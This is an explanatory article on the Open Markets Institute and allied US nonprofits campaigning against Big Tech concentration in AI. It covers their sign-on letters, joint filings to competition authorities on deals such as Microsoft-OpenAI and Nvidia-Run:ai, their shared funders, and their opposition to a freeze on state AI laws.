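# The Open Markets Institute's coalitions on AI competition

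## Who are these groups, and how do they work together?

The Open Markets Institute is an American think tank that campaigns against monopoly. Since 2023 it has extended that campaign to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, arguing that a handful of companies are taking control of the technology through the computing power, data and money they already hold. Its main targets are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it and its allies call Big Tech. It often campaigns with four other US nonprofits: the AI Now Institute, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project. Of the five groups, only AI Now began with AI, while the others came to it from earlier campaigns on monopolies, internet freedom or consumer protection.

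### The five groups

Barry Lynn directs the Open Markets Institute, which says it spent eight years as a program of New America, a larger Washington think tank, before becoming independent in September 2017. The two split when New America dismissed Lynn after what Morris (2017), in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*, described as apparent political pressure from Google, a generous funder of New America and a regular target of Lynn's criticism. Open Markets now also has a Brussels office, led by Max von Thun, with an advisory council that includes a former chief competition economist of the European Commission. Its media center, led by Courtney Radsch, opened in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty and was renamed the Center for Media and Digital Governance in 2026.

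The Open Markets Institute regards AI as partly a familiar problem, and its *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* proposes applying lessons from the regulation of railroads, telecommunications and utilities. The proposal relies mainly on two old rules, non-discrimination and interoperability. Non-discrimination requires a provider to serve all customers on equal terms, much as a railroad had to carry a rival's freight on the same terms as anyone else's. A cloud company (one that rents out computing power) could not give its own AI models better access to its servers than it gives a competitor's. Interoperability requires a provider to let other companies' products connect with its own.

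Of these groups, only the AI Now Institute began by studying AI. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 to study the technology's social effects in fields such as healthcare and law, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Its main method is policy research. In 2021 its leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it. It came to Open Markets' subject because of how the AI industry is structured. If the largest systems need computing power that only a few firms own, studying AI's social effects soon means studying those firms.

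Demand Progress campaigns by mobilizing large numbers of people. David Segal, then a Rhode Island state lawmaker, and the technologist Aaron Swartz started it in late 2010 with an online petition against the Stop Online Piracy Act, an internet censorship bill that later failed. The group says it has nearly a million affiliated activists and counts more than 30 million actions, such as messages to Congress. Its campaign for net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) led it to criticize corporate power more broadly, and it contributed to the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It later turned to AI, campaigning in May 2025 against federal preemption, a measure that would override state AI laws. In 2026 it backed an AI petition to Democratic leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy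 group, also promoted.

Public Citizen is by far the oldest of the five. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen* lists a litigation group and a congressional watchdog among its divisions. According to Public Citizen's *About Us*, it has one million members and supporters, and it sues the government, petitions agencies and lobbies. Its work on AI began with harm to consumers and voters. Its April 2023 report *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023) catalogued the damage that chatbots and image generators could do, and called for a pause until government safeguards were in place. Concentrated power came last in the report's list of ten threats, which also included disinformation, fraud and lost privacy. The same year, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission for rules on "deepfakes", or faked audio and video, in campaign advertising.

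The American Economic Liberties Project grew out of Open Markets. Sarah Miller, Open Markets' deputy director, left to launch it in February 2020, aiming to turn the anti-monopoly movement's ideas into policy. The Irish Times' *Washington lobbyist leading the push to break up corporate monopolies* reported that the group planned a first-year budget of $3 million and that Miller had spent three years guiding liberal groups that wanted the government to break up Facebook. The group employs antitrust lawyers, former federal enforcers and a director of state and local policy, and it covers airlines, healthcare and trade as well as technology. Its work on AI extended its existing campaigns, since the companies it already wanted to break up were buying into the new industry.

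These five groups also have regular co-signers, including the Tech Oversight Project, NextGen Competition, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance and the Revolving Door Project.

### From a signature to a shared report

The loosest form of cooperation is the sign-on letter. One group, or a few, drafts a text and others add their names. Signing commits a group to the words of that letter but not to giving money or staff time or signing the next one, so the lists can get long. In June 2026, more than 130 groups, including Public Citizen, signed a letter to congressional leaders, organized by Demand Progress, opposing a bill that would override state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *Unions, Consumer Advocates & Civil Society Groups Warn*. The signers of a letter that Demand Progress (2025) sent to the White House on the same subject included school superintendents, stage actors and the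 climate campaign 350.org. They said they were "united in opposition" to preemption, but there is no reason to think they agree on much else about AI.

A group's absence from a letter is also weak evidence of its position. Open Markets, Demand Progress and the American Economic Liberties Project signed the letter on AI competition that the Tech Oversight Project (2023) sent to the Biden administration that December, but AI Now and Public Citizen did not. Those two may have objected to something in the letter, or they may just as well have missed an email about it.

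A joint submission is a longer filing by several groups to a regulator that has asked for evidence or is examining a deal. It contains facts and legal argument as well as a demand, so signing one means endorsing the reasoning too. Groups also send joint submissions to congressional inquiries. *Submission from Sally Hubbard and Antitrust Expert Coalition*, for example, presented the views of Open Markets, "joined by the undersigned", to the House antitrust investigation. That phrase describes the usual arrangement fairly well, with one organization drafting the submission and the others signing in support.

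Co-hosting an event takes more work than issuing a joint text but requires less agreement. The hosts have to settle on a program and guest list, and each lends its reputation to the other, but they don't have to approve common wording. Open Markets has co-hosted with AI Now and, for a Brussels conference in October 2025, with the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19.

The closest form of collaboration is the co-written report, in which two groups must agree on the diagnosis, the remedies and the wording. Open Markets wrote *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In *New Report*, Digital Watch summarized it as a call for regulators worldwide to stop a few companies from monopolizing AI. Open Markets' media center has also written a paper on AI and independent journalism with the Washington Monthly Institute. Neither partner is one of the other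 four groups.

Some groups sign these letters under two names because they keep two organizations, a charity and a lobbying arm, for tax reasons. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying on legislation. A "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Demand Progress Action is the lobbying arm and Demand Progress Education Fund the charity, and Sean Vitka runs both, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sean Vitka Biography* (2026).

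The two arms divide their work closely along legal lines. Demand Progress (2023) assigned the lobbying arm to press Congress and the charity to do research, public education and occasional litigation, and to mobilize people to engage with executive agencies. Tax law generally counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so a charity has much more room to petition a regulator than to lobby Congress. The Education Fund therefore headed the 2025 letter to the White House. Public Citizen has a similar split, with a foundation for research and education and a separate corporation for lobbying and organizing.

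### The meeting of November 15, 2023

Open Markets and AI Now publicly launched their alliance on AI with a one-day event in Washington on November 15, 2023. The speakers included two Biden administration officials. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya gave the keynote discussion, and Doha Mekki, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was interviewed on stage. AI Now reported that Bedoya was concerned about vertical integration, in which the same companies own or control most of what it takes to dominate AI, from semiconductors and cloud computing to the models and the interface that people use. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Our First Event on AI Brought Together Policy Experts, Journalists, Creators*, both officials worried that existing tech monopolies had a "leg up" in AI because of their data and cloud businesses.

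The hosts agreed on the problem but proposed different remedies. Von Thun called for structural separation of AI companies, a rule that bars one company from owning two linked businesses, such as a cloud service and an AI developer that depends on it. Lynn wanted non-discrimination rules first, as a foundation for everything else. Myers West proposed requiring cloud services to work with one another, and disputed the industry's premise that more data makes better AI. That dispute goes beyond competition policy, because Myers West was questioning the race to build ever larger models, not just the fact that only three companies are in it. Another panel, which included Tim Wu, President Biden's former adviser on technology and competition, urged policymakers to focus on making AI safer for the public now and leave aside "Terminator scenarios".

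Open Markets used the day to release a report, and von Thun presented its findings. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) set out to join two debates that had mostly run apart, one about generative AI and the other about monopoly power online. Its five main proposals were:

- Ban powerful platforms from discriminating among the people and businesses that depend on their essential services.
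- Treat cloud computing as essential infrastructure, take it out of the hands of the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility.
- Treat the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public in nature, with public-interest rules on who may use it.
- Enforce copyright aggressively on behalf of authors, creators and publishers.
- Undo the mergers, investments and partnerships through which large platforms have gained control over AI developers, and block similar deals in future.

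The report also advised regulators with limited resources to rank their goals, putting threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions first, and to use existing law before asking for new law. The advice to use existing law suits the last two proposals, since copyright and merger law already existed. It fits the second and third less well, because turning Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business into a regulated utility under separate ownership would almost certainly require an act of Congress or a major court victory. Open Markets has kept to the idea and repeated it in a later brief, *AI and Market Concentration*. In November 2026 it followed with *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, on the market and political power that AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user) could give a few companies.

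Lucky timing helped with publicity. Two days after the event, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it soon reinstated, and the journalist Julia Angwin, who had spoken on one of the panels, cited the report in the *New York Times*. Open Markets has since described the event as the first of its kind on concentrated corporate control of AI. It may have been the first such meeting, but others had already made the argument. AI Now had published a report earlier in 2023 on the concentration of AI in Big Tech's hands, and Public Citizen had put the issue on its list in April. The people involved also knew each other, and Claypool and Hunt had thanked Myers West for feedback on their draft.

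### Shared people and shared money

The closest personal tie is between Open Markets and the American Economic Liberties Project. In *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, Lynn said that Open Markets had supported the new group's development, and Miller credited Lynn's team with teaching her the history of anti-monopoly thought. Miller later served as chief of staff to FTC chair Lina Khan and now sits on the project's board. The project's current director, Nidhi Hegde, is another Open Markets alumna.

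Several speakers from November 2023 hold positions at the Open Markets Institute or the American Economic Liberties Project. Bedoya left the FTC in June 2025 and became a senior fellow at the American Economic Liberties Project. Another speaker, the law professor Zephyr Teachout, sits on its board. The Open Markets Institute's *Our People* lists the *Financial Times* columnist Rana Foroohar, who interviewed Mekki, as a member of the institute's board of directors and Angwin as a member of its advisory board.

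AI Now has links to a wider range of groups. *Artificial Power*, its survey of the industry (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), acknowledges "contributions and feedback" from Lynn and von Thun of Open Markets, Hegde and Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, Lisa Gilbert and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, and Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Nobody from Demand Progress is on the list. Such an acknowledgment shows who reads whose drafts, but it does not make the readers co-authors or commit them to the report's conclusions.

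All five groups have also taken money from the same source. The grant list of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, includes each of them within a single year:

| Recipient | Amount | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Open Markets Institute | $200,000 | March 2023 |
| American Economic Liberties Project | $250,000 | May 2023 |
| AI Now | $100,000 | June 2023 |
| Demand Progress Action | $100,000 and $200,000 | August 2023 and February 2024 |
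| Public Citizen | $205,800 | October 2023 |

The Tech Oversight Project received $150,000 in December 2023. Of the eleven groups that signed its letter that month, seven are on the list, directly or through a sister organization. The Ford Foundation is a second common funder. Its *General Support* grant to Open Markets is $715,000 for the two years to September 2026, and its *Core support* grant to the American Economic Liberties Project is $625,000 for work on labor, technology and antitrust. In 2026 AI Now received $500,000 from a pooled fund that Ford and Omidyar Network helped found, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

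Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network's strategy was to fund many nonprofits to create "kind of an echo chamber". The groups' funding does overlap, which is a good reason not to count eleven signatures as eleven independent judgments. It is harder to establish whether the money shapes their positions, because a foundation that wants tougher antitrust enforcement will look for groups that already want it. Lynn's program was attacking monopolies more than a decade before these grants. At Demand Progress, Omidyar Network was the largest named donor in 2022, but its $445,000 made up roughly a quarter of the disclosed income.

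The groups are stricter about corporate money. AI Now, Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project take none, while Demand Progress accepts some for causes that fit its mission, including anti-monopoly work. Demand Progress says this money usually makes up no more than 5% of its income.

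## What have they asked competition authorities to do, and what came of it?

Open Markets and its allies have mostly asked competition authorities to treat some investments in AI developers as takeovers. Since November 2023 they have made this request to the FTC, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). These authorities examined several of the deals, and had often started before the groups wrote to them. None of the completed reviews described here led an authority to block or reverse a deal.

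### How an investment can work like a takeover

To build and sell a large AI model, a developer needs advanced chips, cloud computing, data and a way to reach users. A few companies hold strong positions in each. ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a joint submission by nine groups to the European Commission, puts Nvidia's share of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) at 88%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, and Microsoft and Google also own software that billions of people already use.

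A start-up without these things has to get them from companies it hopes to compete with. The groups say the suppliers use this dependence to obtain rights that normally come with ownership, such as a share of profits, early access to technology or a place in the boardroom. Merger control, the power to review and block acquisitions, usually applies only when one company gains control of another or, in some countries, significant influence over it. Many deals also have to pass a size threshold. The groups argue that a partnership that falls outside those tests can still leave the smaller company unable to threaten the larger one.

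In ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), Open Markets and nine other organizations cited a September 2023 decision by the German competition authority. The authority found that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence over OpenAI as early as 2019. But Microsoft had not needed to report the deal, because it fell below Germany's threshold for transaction value.

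The groups expect such influence to cause several kinds of harm. A cloud company could steer its partner's research away from products that compete with its own, or keep the partner's technology from rivals. It could also abandon its own AI research and rely on the partner's, which competition lawyers call a "reverse killer acquisition". ARTICLE 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) notes that Microsoft stopped supporting its voice assistant Cortana in 2023, and asks which other products it had dropped since the partnership began. The groups suspected that OpenAI was the reason, but had no evidence yet.

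### Microsoft, OpenAI and the observer's seat

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a similar sum in 2021 and reportedly up to $10 billion more in January 2023. Press reports put the total at $13 billion. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and reportedly stood to receive 49% of its profits once early investors had their money back. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft reportedly pressed the board to reverse its decision, then offered jobs to Altman and every other employee. The board relented and reinstated Altman, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on a new board.

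That seat was the main subject of a letter that 23 groups sent on December 20, 2023 to FTC chair Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The signers included Open Markets, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project, but not AI Now. US law restricts serving as a director of two competing companies at once. The groups argued that a nonvoting observer can still hear confidential plans and press for an outcome. They also argued that the FTC had claimed the power in 2022 to act against such arrangements even where the statute's literal wording did not cover them.

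The groups also counted purchases of AI start-ups. Apple had bought 21 since 2017, while Google had bought 21, Meta 18, Microsoft 17 and Amazon 10 since 2010. The groups suggested that these companies might now be taking large minority stakes because the agencies had cracked down on mergers. That is plausible, but the counts can't show it. They don't distinguish a serious rival from a small team of engineers, and a company might take a minority stake because the developer isn't for sale.

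Altman's firing and reinstatement are less clear evidence of Microsoft's control than the groups acknowledged. Their filing to the CMA took the episode as proof that Microsoft "ultimately pulls the strings", but their own December letter noted that Microsoft had learned of the firing at virtually the same time as the public. Microsoft had $13 billion at stake, yet it neither foresaw the decision nor could prevent it, and then it helped to overturn it within days. It seems to have had a great deal of influence in a crisis and less in ordinary times, which does not fit neatly under laws that depend on whether one company controls another.

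The letter asked Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to investigate Big Tech's concentration of control over AI and enforce the antitrust laws. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. By then authorities in Washington, London and Brussels had all looked at the two companies' partnership, so the letter was at most one of several pressures on Microsoft.

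### The 2023 letters and the FTC's inquiry

The December 20 letter was the third in five weeks. On November 17, two days after the Open Markets and AI Now event in Washington, many of the same groups had written to Khan and Kanter with concerns about Big Tech's investments in AI. On December 4 the Tech Oversight Project and ten other groups wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House's National Economic Council. They thought President Biden's executive order on AI did too little about competition. They asked for further guidance and public investment in infrastructure, and asked the White House to explore structural separation and non-discrimination rules. They cited Open Markets' November report and a count of 73 AI start-ups that the five Big Tech companies had bought by May 2023.

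On January 25, 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The commissioners voted 3–0 to use section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies for a study without accusing them of anything. The companies had 45 days to respond. In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, Barry Lynn said the action made clear that regulators "are paying attention to our warnings".

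The letters may have influenced the FTC, but the timing proves little. Fortune (2024) noted that the Altman affair had already prompted antitrust reviews in the UK and the European Union. Khan had publicly warned AI companies about competition in September 2023, before any of the letters. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted, had discussed the same worry on stage at the November event, and Khan had worked at Open Markets before entering government. The agency's leaders hardly needed persuading. A letter with 23 signatures could still have helped them by showing public support, though the FTC's announcement doesn't credit one.

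The FTC issued a staff report on the inquiry on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. It counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three partnerships. According to the agency's summary, the cloud companies had obtained rights to equity and revenue, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. Staff warned that the partnerships could affect access to computing power and engineers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners.

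The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) supported much of the groups' description of the deals. It did not support their legal conclusion because the staff had not tried to reach one, and a notice in the report says it does not assess whether anyone broke the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) agreed with part of the report and dissented from the rest. Days later, Trump made Ferguson chair. That August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain.

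### The European filings

In Europe, Open Markets has worked mainly through joint submissions, and with different partners. Open Markets and ARTICLE 19 joined all six filings below. AI Now joined two, one on generative AI and one on Nvidia, while Demand Progress, Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project joined none. Regular European partners include Foxglove, a British legal campaign group; SOMO, a Dutch research center on multinational companies; and the Balanced Economy Project.

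| Filed | Authority | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2024 | CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger rules (March 2025) |
| January 30, 2024 | Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger rules (June 2024) |
| 2024 | Commission | Competition in generative AI | A consultation, so no decision on a deal |
| May 2024 | CMA | Microsoft and Inflection, Microsoft and Mistral, Amazon and Anthropic | Inflection cleared, the others outside merger rules (2024) |
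| December 10, 2024 | Commission | Nvidia and Run:ai | Cleared without conditions (December 2024) |
| January 27, 2026 | Commission | Google and Wiz | Cleared without conditions (February 2026) |

The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was already reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI when the groups made their submission. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) invited comments from December 8, 2023 to January 3, 2024, and the groups' submission is dated five days after the deadline. It listed 22 questions for the CMA to pursue, including what Microsoft charged OpenAI for computing power and whether Microsoft could see the weights of OpenAI's models (the numerical settings that training produces).

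On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. British law allows a review when one company gains "material influence" over another, and again if that influence grows into control. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not since gained control. The groups had spent much of their filing showing that Microsoft was influential, and the CMA largely agreed, but it needed a recent change in that influence. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, had also argued that the partnership was not a reviewable merger, in its *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* (2023). *Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, also treats the case as one about how control changes over time.

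The Commission had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In June 2024, its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, although the Commission would keep examining whether exclusive terms between the two companies harmed competitors.

The groups came closest to winning a point of law in the case of Inflection, an American start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid about $620 million to license its models. This is an acqui-hire, in which a company takes a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up. In ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), Open Markets and its partners called it a possible "killer acquisition" that had destroyed a rival. The CMA ruled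 that September that the arrangement counted as a merger, so hiring a team and licensing its work can fall under British merger control. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

The CMA never assessed whether the other two deals in that filing would harm competition. Microsoft had put €15 million into Mistral, a French developer that had focused on open models but released a closed one, Mistral Large, on the day the investment was announced. The groups suspected that Microsoft had influenced this change, but the CMA found the investment too small to give Microsoft material influence over Mistral. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon as its primary cloud provider and to train future models on Amazon's chips. Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply to that deal.

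Such results explain why the groups also want new rules. In Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators*, eight organizations, including AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation, asked the Commission to extend EU merger control to AI partnerships and minority investments, and to presume that acquisitions by dominant companies are illegal. The buyer would then have to show that a deal wouldn't harm competition, whereas now the Commission has to show that it would. Digital Merger Watch's *DMWs Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025), an allied filing, reports that Big Tech bought at least 191 companies, in AI and other fields, between 2019 and 2025, and that the Commission investigated eight of those purchases. These figures don't show how many of the other 183 purchases did any harm.

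Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, was an ordinary acquisition, so the argument was about its effects. Run:ai's software shares out work among GPUs so that fewer sit idle. The groups feared that Nvidia would deny the software to rival chipmakers or sell it only in a bundle with its own chips, as they said it already did with its programming tools, CUDA. They asked for an in-depth investigation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition* records that the case had reached Brussels through a referral from Italy's authority.

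The European Commission cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai ten days after the groups filed. According to PYMNTS's *European Commission Approves Nvidia's Proposed Acquisition of Run:ai*, it found that customers had alternatives to Run:ai and that Nvidia could not hamper the compatibility of its chips with competing software. The groups had partly conceded the first point by noting in a footnote that Intel and AMD were working with other suppliers of such software. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute returned to its larger concern, Europe's dependence on one chipmaker. But that dependence existed before the deal, and a merger review covers only what the deal would add.

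The Open Markets Institute also failed to get an in-depth investigation of Google's purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company. Its *Testimony & Comment Letters* lists ARTICLE 19, SOMO and the Balanced Economy Project as partners in the request. Two weeks later the Commission approved the deal, noting that Google trails Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure.

### Scale AI and the FTC's interest in acqui-hires

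The American groups returned to the subject in August 2025, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels the data developers use to train models. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab, and Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. In Public Knowledge's *Investigate Meta’s de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI* (2025), a letter to Ferguson dated August 4, twelve groups asked the FTC to investigate the deal. Open Markets signed, as did Public Citizen, the American Economic Liberties Project and Demand Progress Education Fund, but AI Now again did not. Public Citizen led the effort with NextGen Competition, according to its *FTC Should Investigate Meta’s Acquisition of Scale AI*.

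The groups called the deal a de facto vertical merger, meaning that Meta had in effect bought a supplier its rivals relied on and could now raise their costs or learn their plans from the data they sent for labeling. They considered the 49% non-voting stake a deliberate attempt to stay below the threshold for reporting the deal. They also quoted the agencies' merger guidelines, under which even a partial stake can harm competition if it gives the buyer influence or access to sensitive information.

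Scale's customers seemed to share the second fear. Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI reportedly ended or wound down their work with the company. But their departure weakens the claim that Meta had seized a chokepoint, since companies that can leave a supplier within days presumably have alternatives. The deal may have hurt Scale more than it hurt Meta's rivals. By that December, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, one investor was comparing Scale to a "gutted fish" and the company had laid off 200 employees.

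The groups had also described the deal as a repeat of the "buy or bury" strategy that the FTC was accusing Meta of in court. A judge dismissed that case in November 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reported.

On January 16, 2026, Ferguson announced that the FTC would review acqui-hires. This was close to what the groups had requested, and it came from a Republican chair with no political obligation to them. But the announcement came more than five months after their letter and about three weeks after Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal to license the chip start-up Groq's technology and hire its leaders. The FTC had also been looking at such deals since 2024, when it opened an investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Senators had complained in July 2024 about Amazon's similar arrangement with the start-up Adept, and in their 2026 letter they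 took credit for the informal FTC inquiry that followed. They had complained about a specific deal, and the FTC responded within the same week. That is better evidence of influence than the advocacy groups have for any of their letters, although it too depends on timing.

### Is the AI industry competitive anyway?

Some critics reject the premise. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group skeptical of most new antitrust intervention, has argued that if data and size determined success in generative AI, Google or Meta should have led. Instead, a start-up released ChatGPT, and those companies had to catch up.

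The groups' own evidence partly supports this. In their May 2024 filing they quoted a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in machine learning. They took this as an admission that Microsoft invested in OpenAI to make up for failing to compete. It also shows that one of the world's largest cloud companies had fallen behind despite all the advantages the groups describe. The groups were too gloomy in January 2024, when they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic might in time have threatened the giants, but that "this is not the path we are on". By mid-2025, as the Scale AI letter mentions, OpenAI's relations with Microsoft were so bad that its executives had discussed asking federal regulators to examine the companies' contract. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't captive to Microsoft, but also that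 it had a complaint about Microsoft's power as a supplier.

Whether the partnerships harmed competition depends largely on whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised the same money and computing power elsewhere. If so, the public lost some independent competition, but if not, the partnerships created competitors that would otherwise not exist at this scale. The groups have not really answered this question, and they accepted that Microsoft's support might well help Mistral grow.

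Their main reply is that waiting for proof of harm in AI could mean waiting too long. They pointed out that Google was spending more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals that protected its search engine, and that by the time the US government took it to court, the monopoly was very hard to undo.

They also deny that tough enforcement would slow innovation, citing the American telephone monopoly AT&T, which settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of computing and license more than 7,000 patents to others for free. ARTICLE 19 and its partners quoted economists who found that, over the next five years, patenting rose 25% more in the affected fields than in comparable ones, largely because of small and new companies outside telecommunications. This is good evidence that forcing a monopolist to share its technology can help newcomers, but weaker evidence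 about the effects of stopping a large company from funding them, which is what the groups have most often asked authorities to consider. The case is more relevant to their other proposals, such as making cloud companies serve every AI developer on equal terms, as British Telecom's network arm, Openreach, has to serve rival broadband providers.

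## What have they campaigned for beyond antitrust cases?

In 2025 the groups' work on AI spread well beyond mergers and partnerships, mainly because the government's agenda changed. Soon after returning to office, President Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI a national goal and required an "AI action plan" by July. In May a House committee approved a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The groups could not counter either policy by asking the FTC to investigate another deal. They needed the support of unions, teachers, parents and artists, who cared about much more than market concentration.

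### The People's AI Action Plan

When the White House asked for public comments on its plan, Open Markets sent a full program of its own. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), dated March 15, repeated the institute's older demands on mergers and cloud computing and added several more. Open Markets wanted less federal contract money to go to Big Tech. It also wanted regulators to be able to make companies that had misused people's data delete both the data and the algorithms built on it, because a fine might leave those companies' advantage in place.

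Open Markets seems to have written with a Republican administration in mind. It promised an AI industry that "leads the world", and one of its examples of cloud companies' power over speech was Amazon's suspension of Parler, a right-wing social network, after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

The coalition that formed by July made no such effort. On July 22, 2025, the day before Trump announced the White House plan, more than 90 organizations launched a People's AI Action Plan to counter it. AI Now helped organize the coalition, and its co-director Sarah Myers West later said it had grown to over 100 groups, according to the AI Now Institute. All five groups signed, Demand Progress through its charity. So did teachers' and service workers' unions, climate campaigns and the Writers Guild of America East. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan*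 (2025) records that the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank that dismissed Barry Lynn in 2017, also signed.

Despite its name, the joint text is a statement of aims. When the AI Now Institute published it, the institute said the "concrete pathways" would come from the members' own work. The White House plan aimed to expand the AI industry and remove rules that might slow it down, while the coalition wanted to judge AI by what it did for jobs, public services, children and the environment. The coalition also wanted teachers, health workers, parents and the communities most affected to decide where AI is used. But the White House could direct federal agencies to carry out its plan, while the coalition had not proposed a bill.

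A comparison with the March filing shows how much of one member's program a broad coalition can carry:

| Subject | Open Markets' filing, March 2025 | Coalition statement, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Block mergers and partnerships, make companies sell conflicting businesses such as cloud | "Relief from the tech monopolies", with no method |
| Cloud computing | Regulate it as a public utility | Nothing |
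| Public investment | Build public computing capacity, fund open-source AI | Nothing |
| Training data | Require permission from creators and publishers | Nothing |
| Work | Enforce existing labor law | Good, stable jobs and a say for workers over AI |
| Environment | Enforce existing environmental law | Clean and affordable energy, protection of air and water |
| Refusing AI | Nothing | Never use some AI technologies at all |

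The coalition kept Open Markets' complaint about monopolies but dropped all of its remedies, probably because it had to in order to get 90 signatures. One signer, a group called Stop Gen AI, would have struggled to endorse public spending on open-source models.

Open Markets supplied its remedies separately, by contributing the competition roadmap it had written with Mozilla. Its *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* lists open and competitive AI first among the coalition's priorities, whereas the joint statement covers monopolies only after jobs, public institutions, children's safety and energy.

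### The fight over state AI laws

A draft budget bill that the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed on May 14, 2025 would have barred states and cities from enforcing their laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The Open Markets Institute called this a "democracy-free decade" in *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*. Courtney Radsch of its media center connected the proposal with Trump's firing of the head of the US Copyright Office a day earlier, reportedly because of a report that displeased the AI industry. State laws also matter to an anti-monopoly group because it can turn to them when federal agencies lose interest.

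Demand Progress organized the main letters. Public Citizen and the American Economic Liberties Project signed its *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to Congress on May 19, but Open Markets and AI Now did not. The signers overstated their case when they argued that the freeze on state AI laws would let a company deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being accountable to anyone, since they also acknowledged that general laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply. Their better point was that regulators often can't enforce general laws without AI-specific rules that require companies to disclose how their systems work.

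The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze, and Trump signed the budget bill without it on July 4. Demand Progress later wrote that the House and Senate had both voted overwhelmingly against the freeze, but the 99–1 vote was only in the Senate. The letter may have helped, as may complaints from states. A PBS report that the groups later cited linked those complaints to the Senate's decision.

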